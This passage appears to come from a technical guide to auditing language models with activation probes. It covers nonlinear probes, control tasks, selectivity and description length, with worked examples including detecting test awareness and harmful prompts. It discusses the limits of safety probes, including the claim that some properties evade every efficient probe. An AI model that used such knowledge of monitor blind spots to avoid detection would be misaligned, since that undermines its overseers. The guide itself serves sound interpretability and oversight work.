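A hidden layer can fail too. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. A recurrent network takes in one token at a time and has to hold the whole sequence in a single vector, its state. Large networks gave each position in the sequence its own group of directions. Those with only 48 or 64 coordinates gave each token one direction and marked its position by *magnitude*. In a simplified model of this code, the state after the last token is

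h = e₁ + γe₂ + γ²e₃ + …,

where eⱼ is the vector for the token in position j and γ is 0.4. All the later tokens together have less than 0.7 of the weight of the first, so the first token dominates and the output layer can identify it. Subtracting e₁ leaves the second token dominant, and so on, one layer of the onion at a time. To read the third token, a probe has to identify and remove the first two.

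On networks with 64 coordinates, a linear probe had an accuracy of 0.01 and an ordinary multilayer perceptron 0.04, while a probe that Csordás and colleagues designed to remove one token at a time reached 0.97. On networks with 1,024 coordinates, the linear probe reached 0.99.

The purpose-built probe's score was not enough to identify which code a network uses, because the probe also scored 0.96 on 64-coordinate networks trained without feedback from their own previous outputs, where an ordinary linear probe scored 0.89. Editing the state gave better evidence. Adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position, replaced the token correctly 87% of the time in the networks with the onion code and 41% of the time in the others. Edits that assumed a linear code worked at most 1% of the time in the onion networks.

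Lack of space may explain why the onion code appears. A separate direction for every token in every position would require about 300 directions in a space of 64 dimensions, whereas the onion code needs 30. Csordás and colleagues found the code only in small recurrent networks and did not look for it in transformers. They argue that large language models also have to fit a huge number of features into a comparatively small vector, which could create similar pressure, but that is not evidence that these models have onion codes. An audit cannot rely on general-purpose probe families to cover every possible code. Csordás and colleagues thought of the peeling probe only after they examined the network's gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state, and saw them gradually closing at the same time.

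### Plotting accuracy against complexity

An auditor who runs a series of probes must choose which scores to report. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) recommends reporting the whole trade-off between complexity and accuracy. It plots each probe as a point, with complexity on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto frontier is the curve through all such probes.

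The scores for "country" in the BlueDot puzzle are a small example, using the number of fitted parameters as a crude measure of complexity. The norm probe has two parameters and an AUC of 0.79, and the quadratic probe on eight components has 45 and an AUC of 0.973. Both lie on the frontier of the general-purpose probes, as does the hidden-layer probe, with an AUC of 0.987. The linear probe lies well below the frontier, with 65 parameters and an AUC of 0.487. An audit that included this curve would show that the linear probe, the usual starting point, was the wrong shape for the feature.

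Parameter counts have the weaknesses described above, and Pimentel and colleagues use better measures. Two of them apply to linear probes with a weight matrix W. The rank of W is the number of independent directions that the probe uses. The nuclear norm is a smoother version of the rank:

‖W‖* = Σ σᵢ(W),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main axes. Training then minimises the probe's total loss plus λ‖W‖*, and raising λ forces the probe to be simpler.

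Rank and nuclear norm are of little help in a typical audit with a yes-or-no label. A linear probe for such a label has a single row of weights, so its rank is always 1 and its nuclear norm is the Euclidean length of that row. Neither measure works for comparing a linear probe with one that has a hidden layer.

The third measure is how well the probe can memorise random labels. The auditor shuffles the labels, trains the same kind of probe on them and records its accuracy on the training data. Because the shuffled labels bear no relation to the activations, any accuracy above chance comes from memorisation. A stricter version also shuffles the words of the text, so that the probe cannot use regularities in the language to memorise more easily. Both versions differ from a control task, which assigns random labels to groups of inputs and scores the probe on new examples.

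Memorisation works best as a measure when there are more examples than coordinates. With fewer examples than coordinates, every unrestricted probe on the full activation would sit at the right-hand edge of the plot. The auditor can spread the probes out by projecting the activations onto fewer components, by penalising large weights, or by using *dropout*, which switches off random inputs or units during training.

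Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks with zero to five hidden layers for each combination of language, representation and task, and another 100 linear probes under the two matrix measures. If simplicity were the only criterion, the best representation would be a one-hot code, which gives every word its own coordinate and encodes no context. On part-of-speech labels in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. Wider probes barely improved on simple ones.

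They attribute this to the task. A dictionary that looked up each word's label in the training data got 86% of the English parts of speech right, so context could add little. When they switched to predicting whole syntax trees, the curves separated. They summarise each curve by its hypervolume, the area beneath it within a fixed range of complexity. For English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also scored higher in three of the other four languages, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

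An auditor can make the same comparison by drawing a second curve for vectors that contain only the words of the prompt. If that curve matches the one for the model's activations, the label is too easy to predict to reveal anything about the model, even if the scores are high. Pimentel and colleagues advise against publishing the hypervolume without the curve. A single number doesn't show whether a model scores higher with simple probes, complex ones or both.

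### What nonlinear detectors have gained on language models

On large language models, the gains from nonlinear probes have so far been small. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used a kernel probe that also learns which directions matter. It starts from the kernel

K_M(h, h′) = exp( −√((h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′)) / L ),

which is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart, with L setting how fast. M is a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. The method fits the coefficients α to the labels with M equal to the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally. It then computes the gradient of the score at every training activation and replaces M with the average product of each gradient with itself:

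M = (1/n) Σ ∇s(hᵢ) ∇s(hᵢ)ᵀ.

Directions in which the score changes a lot now get more weight, and the method repeats both steps. The eigenvectors of the final M with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that affect the probe's score most.

This helps locate an axis but can't show how the network uses it. If the score is w · h, its gradient is w, and M is wwᵀ. If the score is (w · h)², the gradient is 2(w · h)w, and M is again a multiple of wwᵀ. In the BlueDot puzzle, M could have pointed to the food axis for both "food" and "country". The auditor would still have to plot the labels against the projection to learn that one depends on its sign and the other on its magnitude.

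Oldfield and colleagues tested polynomials up to degree five as detectors of harmful prompts, training them on 86,800 examples from the WildGuardMix dataset. They fitted the linear probe first and froze it, then added the quadratic terms and froze those, and so on for each higher degree. Stopping at degree one gives exactly the linear probe, so one can measure what each further degree adds to it. In use, the higher-degree terms need to run only on prompts that the lower-degree terms classify with low confidence.

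The table compares both methods with linear probes on a single layer. The first four rows give accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B, and the baseline is the better of two linear methods. The last four give F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags.

| Source | Test | Linear | Nonlinear | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaglehole and colleagues | HaluEval, hallucinated answers | 92.8 | 91.6 | −1.2 |
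| Beaglehole and colleagues | HaluEval, general | 78.6 | 82.0 | 3.4 |
| Beaglehole and colleagues | FAVA, hallucinated text | 62.6 | 63.9 | 1.3 |
| Beaglehole and colleagues | HaluEval-Wild, six types of query | 68.6 | 70.2 | 1.6 |
| Oldfield and colleagues | WildGuardMix, Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Oldfield and colleagues | WildGuardMix, Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| Oldfield and colleagues | WildGuardMix, gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
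| Oldfield and colleagues | WildGuardMix, Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

Only one of the kernel method's three gains, on the general HaluEval test, is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, accuracy varied by three to six points between random splits. Combining layers helped more than making the boundary nonlinear. On the general HaluEval test, linear regression scored 78.6% on the best layer and 84.0% when Beaglehole and colleagues combined all layers, while the best combination that included the kernel method reached 84.6%. However, when a probe combines layers, its success no longer shows that any single layer contains the information.

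The gain from a polynomial probe over a linear one can depend on which data an auditor measures it on. For Qwen3, the polynomial probe of Oldfield and colleagues beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on validation data split off from the training set, but by only 0.04 points on the separate test set. For every model and probe family, the score was about nine to thirteen points lower on the test set than on the validation data, a drop several times the largest difference between families.

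A probe's average gain can understate its gain on particular kinds of input. Oldfield and colleagues report improvements of up to 10% over the linear probe for certain categories of harmful prompt, so an auditor interested in one rare kind of behaviour should compare the probes on that kind separately. Oldfield and colleagues did not test polynomials on small datasets, where they expect overfitting to require stronger penalties. They also did not find a clean geometric form like the one in the puzzle. For a prompt asking how to build a nuclear bomb, the quadratic probe's score was 18.11, and the pairs of coordinates that raised it most contributed about 0.005 each.

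Whether a small gain in accuracy matters depends on the claim. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports preliminary tests in which nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones but led to the same conclusions about which models and layers encoded direction better. Such comparisons can still hold with a poorly chosen probe family if the choice affects the models or layers equally, but a poor choice can undermine a claim that a property is missing altogether.

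A small gain from a quadratic probe also does not prove that the remaining structure is linear. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) fits the best linear map from the input to the output of each block between attention layers, then adds quadratic terms of rank 16. Across 36 blocks, the quadratic terms raised R², the share of variance explained, by a median of less than 0.01 and by at most 0.13. The improvement had almost no correlation (0.004) with how much variance the linear map had left unexplained. The blocks do compute something nonlinear, but products of two projections capture little of it. The maps predicted each block's whole output rather than a labelled concept, so the result is only indirectly relevant to an audit. It is still a good reason to try a probe with a hidden layer after a quadratic probe fails.

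### When to stop widening

The auditor should choose the series of probes and the stopping rule together, before training any probe, and write down the layers, the number of components, the sizes of the hidden layers and the smallest improvement that will count. Otherwise the auditor can too easily stop at the first result they like.

The auditor should run at least the quadratic probe and a probe with a small hidden layer even when the linear probe does fairly well. On Othello-GPT, the linear probes for black and white discs did well enough to suggest a moderately good encoding, but a probe with a hidden layer did far better. If neither nonlinear probe improves on the linear one by more than the margin set in advance, the auditor should report the linear probe.

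The margin has to exceed the noise. For independent examples, the standard error of an AUC of A is at most

√( A(1 − A) / n ),

where n is the number of examples in the rarer class. For an AUC of 0.90 with 100 positive examples, this is 0.03, so an improvement of 0.01 is no reason to prefer a wider probe. Since all the probes score the same held-out examples, the auditor can get a tighter estimate by resampling those examples many times and recording how much the *difference* between two probes varies.

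The auditor should also stop widening the probe when the comparison scores rise as fast as the real one. If a larger hidden layer gains five points on the audited model and five on a randomly initialised one, the gain is not evidence of anything the model learned in training. Hewitt and Liang apply the same reasoning to random labels when they choose a probe's size by its selectivity. If the held-out score falls while the training score is perfect, a wider probe is unlikely to help, and the auditor needs more examples or stronger penalties.

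When only a wide probe succeeds, the auditor should look for the narrowest probe that does nearly as well, as the solver of the puzzle did. A finding that one squared projection predicts the label is much easier to check on new prompts than a finding that 1,024 hidden units do. It also gives the auditor a specific axis to use in later experiments that test whether the model uses the property. If no narrow probe comes close, the auditor can claim only that the larger family extracts the information, and the argument that the model computed it depends more on the control task.

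If every probe in the series fails, the report should list the probe families, layers and numbers of examples tried, and state that none of the probes found the property. Failed probes can't prove that the property is absent, however many are tried. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there are properties no efficient probe of any form can learn from the activations.

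## Building a control task and measuring selectivity

A control task measures how well a probe can score by memorising. The auditor keeps the activations and the set of possible labels, but replaces the real labels with random ones, giving the same label to every member of a group, such as all occurrences of one word. The labels are random, so the model cannot have learned anything in training that predicts them. A probe that gets them right on held-out data must have recognised the group and stored a label for it. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control task, memorising could account for nearly all of its success.

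### The original construction

Hewitt and Liang designed the method for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They group the data by word type, meaning an entry in the vocabulary, which may occur many times in the text. The construction has four steps:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each type, giving each tag the same probability as its share of the real labels. This keeps the label frequencies, and therefore the value of guessing, about the same in both tasks.
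3. Give every occurrence of the type that tag, whatever the context. If "run" draws the adverb tag, it is an adverb in every sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the new labels and score it on held-out sentences.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

The probe can do better than guessing only on types that it met in training, because the tag of a new type is independent of everything else. Let s be the share of test words whose type occurs in the training data, and c the accuracy of guessing. The highest control accuracy that a probe can expect is

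s + (1 − s)c.

If s is 95% and c is 10%, the ceiling is 95.5%, so a control accuracy of 93% would mean the probe had memorised nearly everything it could.

Some tasks need a different kind of random label. In dependency edge prediction, the probe finds the position of the word that a given word depends on in the sentence's syntax tree. A random position such as "ninth word" would not exist in a short sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, which give the answer as the word itself, the first word or the last word. When the valid answers vary between examples, an auditor can likewise randomly assign rules that always give a valid answer.

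### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model. They trained on up to 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated English corpus. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The bilinear probe extends the linear probe to pairs of words. It scores a pair by multiplying one word's activation by a matrix and then by the other word's activation.

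| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |
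| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear, weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer, weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers, 50 units each | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

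On part-of-speech tagging, a probe with a 1,000-unit hidden layer scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task. Memorising could easily explain the 0.1-point gain. Linear probes can memorise too, since this one got 71.2% of words right on the control task, where the tags are random.

A control accuracy of 92.8% shows how well the probe could have done by memorising, not that memorising produced 92.8 of the 97.3 points on the real task. The linear probe memorised much less and still reached 97.2% on the real task, which suggests that most of the information about tags was easy to read.

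Hewitt and Liang also looked at which words the probes got wrong. Probes with a hidden layer often tagged the singular name "Systems", in "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural proper noun, while linear probes rarely made this mistake. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden layer combined two signals, one for proper nouns and one for a plural ending, into a category that did not fit the word. If they are right, extra capacity can distort a finding even when it hardly changes the average score.

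### Limiting what a probe can memorise

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 was the most effective way to limit the probe on part-of-speech tags. It lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked best on dependency edges. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences helped with tags, presumably because learning a general rule takes fewer examples than learning a separate label for every word. On dependency edges, it lowered real-task accuracy too much.

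Dropout, then the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably help those with hidden layers. Hewitt and Liang found that 40% dropout lowered selectivity on tags from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. The same setting raised selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 for the linear probe on tags and from 6.6 to 16.7 for the bilinear probe on dependency edges. Stopping training early made little difference on tags but helped probes with hidden layers on dependency edges.

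No limit on probe complexity worked over a broad range of settings, so an auditor has to try several sizes and penalties and check each against the control task. The search should use validation data, because choosing the setting with the best selectivity on the test set would bias the result. This sensitivity to settings is one reason to also compare code lengths on the same control task.

On dependency edges, the most accurate tuned probe had two hidden layers and reached 92.8%, against 91.0% for the tuned bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax trees, which would mean that this information is encoded nonlinearly. The evidence is thin. The probe with two hidden layers also scored 6.7 points higher on the control task, so it may have gained its 1.8 points by memorising. The probe with one hidden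 layer led the bilinear probe by 3.3 points before tuning but trailed it by 0.5 afterwards.

### Choosing the groups in an audit

In an audit, each example is usually a whole transcript, represented by one activation, often from the last token. No two transcripts are identical, so there is no direct counterpart to a word type. If the auditor gave each transcript its own random label, a probe would learn nothing that applied to new transcripts and would score at chance on them.

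The material used to build the transcripts often repeats across them. Two hundred conversations may come from 20 scenario templates, cover a handful of topics or open with one of a few stock phrases. In Donnelly and colleagues' section-sign experiments, the first word of a BBH prompt predicted the label almost perfectly. A control task should group transcripts by a feature that the probe could detect and use to look up the label. An auditor can find candidates by reviewing how the dataset was made and noting every feature that several transcripts share and that correlates with the label. Each serious candidate needs its own control task, since randomising labels by template reveals little about whether the probe can detect the topic.

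The method needs many groups. Suppose the transcripts cover six topics, three with positive labels and three with negative ones. There are only 20 ways to choose the three positive topics. One is the real labelling and another is its reverse, which any probe fits equally well by flipping the signs of its weights. If the positives all come from one dataset and the negatives from another, no useful control labelling exists, and the auditor has to collect positives and negatives from the same sources.

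The right control also depends on whether the real label varies within a group. If every version of a scenario has the same label, as when the label records whether the scenario is a test, the auditor gives each scenario a random label. If the label records the model's own reaction, it can differ between versions of one scenario, and the probe's shortcut is to learn how *often* each scenario produces the reaction. Suppose that half the scenarios produce it 80% of the time and the other half 20%. A probe that knows only which half a transcript belongs to has an AUC of

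0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80.

Suppose that 80% of transcripts are positive in half of the scenarios and 20% are positive in the other half. A probe that only recognizes which half a transcript comes from would have an AUC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. The first term is the chance that the positive example comes from the 80% half and the negative one from the 20% half, and the second gives half credit for ties. To measure this shortcut, the auditor shuffles the real labels among the transcripts of each scenario, which preserves each scenario's rate of positive labels but removes any other link between labels and transcripts. A real AUC of 0.84 would then be only 0.04 above the control, and the auditor could not claim that the probe tracks the model's reactions from one transcript to the next.

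### A worked example with 200 templates

Suppose an auditor has 200 scenario templates, 100 framed as tests and 100 as ordinary use, and ten paraphrases of each. Each of the resulting 2,000 transcripts has the label of its template. The auditor needs two test sets, one with new paraphrases of templates used in training and one with new templates, because a probe that identifies templates will do well on the first and badly on the second.

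The auditor sets aside 40 templates, 20 of each kind, with all 400 of their transcripts. For each of the remaining 160 templates, the auditor puts eight paraphrases in the training set and two in a test set. The auditor then trains one probe on the resulting 1,280 transcripts and tests it separately on the 320 test transcripts from the same templates and the 400 from the templates set aside.

For the control task, the auditor shuffles the labels separately within the 160 training templates and the 40 held-out templates, so that both sets stay balanced. A single shuffle of all 200 could put 85 positive labels in the training set and leave only 15 in the held-out set, and a probe that had learned to favour positives would then score a little below 50% on the held-out templates. The control probe should have the same form, penalties and training procedure as the real one.

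On the seen templates, the ceiling is 100% and guessing scores 50%. If the probe memorises a share m of the templates and guesses on the rest, its control accuracy is

m + (1 − m)/2 = ½ + m/2.

With two equally common labels, a control accuracy of 75% means that the probe has memorised half of the templates, and selectivity cannot exceed 50 points unless the probe does worse than guessing on the control task. The 26 points that the linear probe reached with 45 tags are therefore not a suitable benchmark for an audit with two labels.

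On the unseen templates, the expected control accuracy is 50% for every probe, whatever its width, because a new template's random label is independent of everything in the training data. Selectivity is then real-task accuracy minus 50 percentage points, so it ranks the probes exactly as accuracy does, and the control task adds no information. Real-task accuracy on these templates is still useful because it shows whether the probe has learned something that holds beyond its training templates.

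The table gives three invented outcomes, in per cent.

| Real, seen templates | Control, seen templates | Real, unseen templates | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 97 | 55 | The probe memorised the templates |
| 98 | 97 | 90 | The probe could have memorised the templates, but it also learned something that applies to new ones |
| 92 | 60 | 90 | The probe had little capacity to memorise and learned something that applies to new templates |

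In the second outcome, an auditor without unseen templates would have dismissed the probe because of its selectivity of one point. The third outcome supports the same claim with a probe that is easier to defend. Neither outcome shows that the probe found test awareness, because the new templates may share some other feature with the old ones. For example, if the same person wrote all the test scenarios, the probe may have learned that person's style.

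Even a linear probe can memorize labels in this example, because with 4,096 coordinates it can fit any labels on the 1,280 training transcripts. If paraphrases of a template have similar activations, it could score close to 100% on the control task too. On 12 principal components, it is guaranteed to fit arbitrary labels on only 13 separate points, far fewer than the 160 templates.

The 400 transcripts from unseen templates also provide less evidence than 400 independent transcripts would. If the probe treats all ten paraphrases alike, the test set amounts to 40 independent cases. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is then √(0.25/40), or about 8 points instead of 2.5. A control probe that scores 60% on unseen templates has probably done so by chance. The auditor should therefore repeat the control with at least 20 different shuffles and report the average and the spread. With more shuffles,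 this becomes a permutation test. An average that stays clearly above 50% on unseen templates points to an error in the pipeline, such as a leak of test labels into training.

### Controls for position in a chain of thought

A token's position can also be a group. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied the chain of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 sets of questions, telling each model once to reason step by step and once to answer directly. They then copied the activation at each reasoning token, one at a time, into the last position of the direct prompt and recorded whether the model now answered correctly. They used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied activation.

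The probes had a mean AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Mehrafarin and Konstas split the data by question, so no chain appeared in both the training and test sets. But the same token positions occurred in both sets, and activations from early positions produced the right answer more often than those from later ones. A probe could therefore have done well by detecting an activation's position in the chain.

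They tested this with both kinds of control described above. One gave each position a fixed random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among the activations at the same position, so each position kept its true success rate.

| Mean AUC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

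The shuffled control is more relevant here because it preserves the actual advantage of early positions. That advantage raised AUC only a few hundredths above guessing. Selectivity against this control averaged 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, and was positive for all 50 probes.

At least one of the 50 probes found almost nothing. The lowest selectivity, 0.042, came from Qwen on questions about causal judgement, where the AUC on the real labels was 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across folds. For the other probes, the control rules out position as the main explanation, but not the content of the token. Numbers or names in the reasoning may be more useful to copy than words such as "the". Because the shuffle also breaks the link between a token's content and its label, anything the probe gained from that link counts towards selectivity. A control that shuffled labels only among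 occurrences of the same token would test whether token content explains the result.

Mehrafarin and Konstas dropped the control with random labels for each position when they applied probes from one task to another. The two tasks' random labels are unrelated, so the control would have scored at chance for the same reason as on unseen templates.

### When every test input is new

*Steerable but Not Decodable* used a control task with unseen inputs only. The study trained its probes to predict the answer to short tasks, such as giving the capital of a country. It wrote each input with eight prompt templates and kept all eight versions on the same side of the train-test split, so no test country appeared in training under any wording.

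Of the 591 probes that got at least 95% of their training examples right, 426 scored below 10% on held-out inputs, with a prediction counting as right if the answer was among the probe's top ten guesses. The other 165 scored at least 50%. The study describes this as the problem that control tasks were designed to detect, but testing on held-out inputs was enough to show the auditor the failures without a control task.

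Some of these failures are probably weak evidence about memorising or about the model. To form the past tense of a new verb, the probe has to output a word that may never have been a correct answer in training, in which case its output weights for that word had no correct examples to learn from. For the base version of Gemma 2, the probe scored zero on past tenses, although the model's own output layer, applied to intermediate activations, had the right answer in its top ten 67% of the time. On broader categories, where many inputs share an answer such as "animal", the probe on the same model scored 93% and its control scored 20%. An auditor who holds out whole groups should check that every label in the test set also occurs in training, though this is rarely a problem with yes-or-no labels.

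The control task did catch one kind of error on new inputs. It showed that the high scores on object colours were no better than those from guessing the ten most common answers. An auditor could also find this without a control task, by scoring those ten guesses directly.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that control tasks do not apply when the test items are new. They trained linear probes to read how often a given letter occurs in a word, using different words for training and testing. The probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers, even though the models themselves often gave the wrong count. A probe that had memorised counts for the training words could not have used them for new words, so Datta and colleagues conclude that the problem of memorisation "simply does not arise here".

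This is correct for whole words, by the same reasoning as for unseen templates, but it doesn't cover smaller units. Models split many words into several tokens, and in the main test the probe read the activation at a word's last token. Two different words can end in the same token, such as "ing", so the probe could have learned how many times a letter usually occurs in words with that ending. Datta and colleagues split the data by token when they probed individual tokens, but for whole words they describe only a split by word. A control task that assigns a random count to each final token would show how much the probe could gain this way. Similarly, new templates in an audit rule out memorising by template, but the probe may already have seen their topics, opening phrases and sources in training.

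### Control accuracy depends on the activations

Hewitt and Liang describe the control task as one that only the probe itself can learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this idea on GPT-2. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should stay the same when the model's weights are random. They compared a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and a method with no separate classifier, in which they trained vectors to place before the text so that the language model itself would output the label.

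| Method | Real, trained GPT-2 | Control, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real, random GPT-2 | Control, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods on the random network, almost to zero for prompting. To memorise a tag for each word, a probe must tell the words apart, which is harder with some activations than with others. The two checks also give conflicting results for prompting. It has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it memorises most, but it also learns least from a random network, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it learns little by itself.

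The objection is right about what control accuracy measures, but it is a smaller problem for ordinary probes than for prompting. The linear probe does better than the one with hidden layers on both checks, with higher selectivity and a lower score on the random network. Prompting differs because it works through the model's own layers, so randomising the weights breaks the method as well as the representation. Li and colleagues suggest that noise in the random network may prevent the prompt from learning.

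Hewitt and Liang found that control accuracy depends on the layer, and used this to interpret a difference between layers. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its accuracy on the control task was also higher on the first layer (71.2% against 65.2%). They argue that the first layer makes the word easier to identify, which helps a probe guess the tag, so the higher part-of-speech accuracy need not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

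They also tested a version of ELMo in which the recurrent layers had random weights. A probe with one hidden layer predicted the tags with 97.1% accuracy from this version and 97.0% from the trained second layer. Accuracy showed no benefit from training, but selectivity was 1.6 points for the untrained version and 8.8 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network.

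In that experiment random weights made memorising easier, whereas in GPT-2 they made it harder, probably because the untrained ELMo kept its trained word vectors while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights. An auditor who runs a control task on a randomly initialised model should say which parts were random. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the activations, so auditors can use it to compare probes on one layer fairly directly. A difference in selectivity between layers or models may come from performance on the real task or from how easily the probe can identify the group. Readers can tell which only if the auditor reports accuracy on both the real and control tasks.

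Selectivity is also hard to compare between studies, so no single level counts as good in every audit. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) tested a part-of-speech probe with one hidden layer on the language model RoBERTa. It scored 96% on the real task and 63% on the control task, a selectivity of 33 points, against 4.5 for the comparable probe on ELMo. But the two studies used different models and corpora, and Starace and colleagues used 17 tags where the ELMo study used 45. They also stopped the control probe after as many training steps as the real probe had taken. If random labels take longer to learn, equal training understates how much the probe could memorise.

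### Selectivity can hide a nonlinear encoding

An auditor who always picks the probe with the highest selectivity will tend to pick a linear one. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe, the linear and bilinear ones were the most selective on both tasks. On dependency edges, the auditor would select the bilinear probe and discard the more accurate one with two hidden layers, which gave the only sign of nonlinear structure in the experiment.

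The bias matters most when a linear probe can partly read a property. On Othello-GPT, linear probes classified squares as black, white or empty with 75.0% accuracy, and nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. If the linear probe had scored 40% on a control task and the nonlinear one 80%, their selectivity would have been 35 and 18.7 points, and the auditor would have reported that the network encoded the board only moderately well when it encoded it very well. The danger is smaller when the linear probe fails completely, as it did on "country" in the BlueDot puzzle, because a probe at chance on the real task has little or no selectivity.

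Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may want a probe with hidden layers to extract nonlinear features, and suggest using selectivity to choose its settings. For an audit, this means comparing selectivity only within a probe family, to find the smallest hidden layer or strongest penalty that preserves accuracy on the real task. Comparisons between families should use real-task accuracy on unseen groups, where memorising the groups cannot help. If the nonlinear probe is still more accurate there by more than the margin fixed in advance, its low selectivity on seen groups is not a reason to discard it.

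Shrinking the hidden layer can make a probe miss a property that is present. When Hewitt and Liang cut the layer from 1,000 units to 10 in a part-of-speech probe, control accuracy fell by 12.2 points and real accuracy by only 0.1, so the lost capacity had been used almost entirely for memorisation. But if real accuracy on unseen groups also falls, the property may need the larger probe. The auditor should then keep that probe and report its control accuracy beside its real accuracy.

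## Measuring description length

Accuracy on unseen groups measures how well a trained probe performs, but not how much effort it took to reach that performance. A narrow probe that finds a pattern after 100 labels and a wide one that needs 900 can finish with the same accuracy. Description length combines final quality and effort in one measure. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations but neither the labels nor the probe.

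### Why cross-entropy is a code length

Suppose a sender has the activations h₁ to hₙ and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, and the two can agree on a method beforehand.

A code gives each possible sequence of labels its own string of zeros and ones. The receiver has to know where a string ends, so no string may be the beginning of another. This limits the number of short strings. If L(y) is the length of the string for the sequence y, then

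Σ 2^(−L(y)) ≤ 1, summed over all possible sequences.

A probe's probabilities for all the sequences also add up to 1. The sender can therefore give each sequence a string of −log₂ q(y | h) bits, rounded up, and stay within the limit. The rounding happens once for the whole sequence, so it costs less than one bit. If the probe predicts each label separately, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add:

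L = −Σ log₂ q(yᵢ | hᵢ).

The number of bits needed to encode the labels using the probe's predictions is the probe's total cross-entropy loss in base 2. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, one at 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one at 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. Most machine-learning libraries report the loss in nats, which use natural logarithms, so the auditor has to divide by 0.693 to get bits.

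Without a probe, the sender can use the uniform code, which uses log₂ K bits per label for K classes. When one label is much more common than the other, a code based on label frequencies is a stricter baseline. For the section sign on WildChat prompts, that baseline is the label entropy of 0.60 bits, so a probe that needed 0.70 bits would beat the uniform code but do worse than the frequency-based code, which needs no probe.

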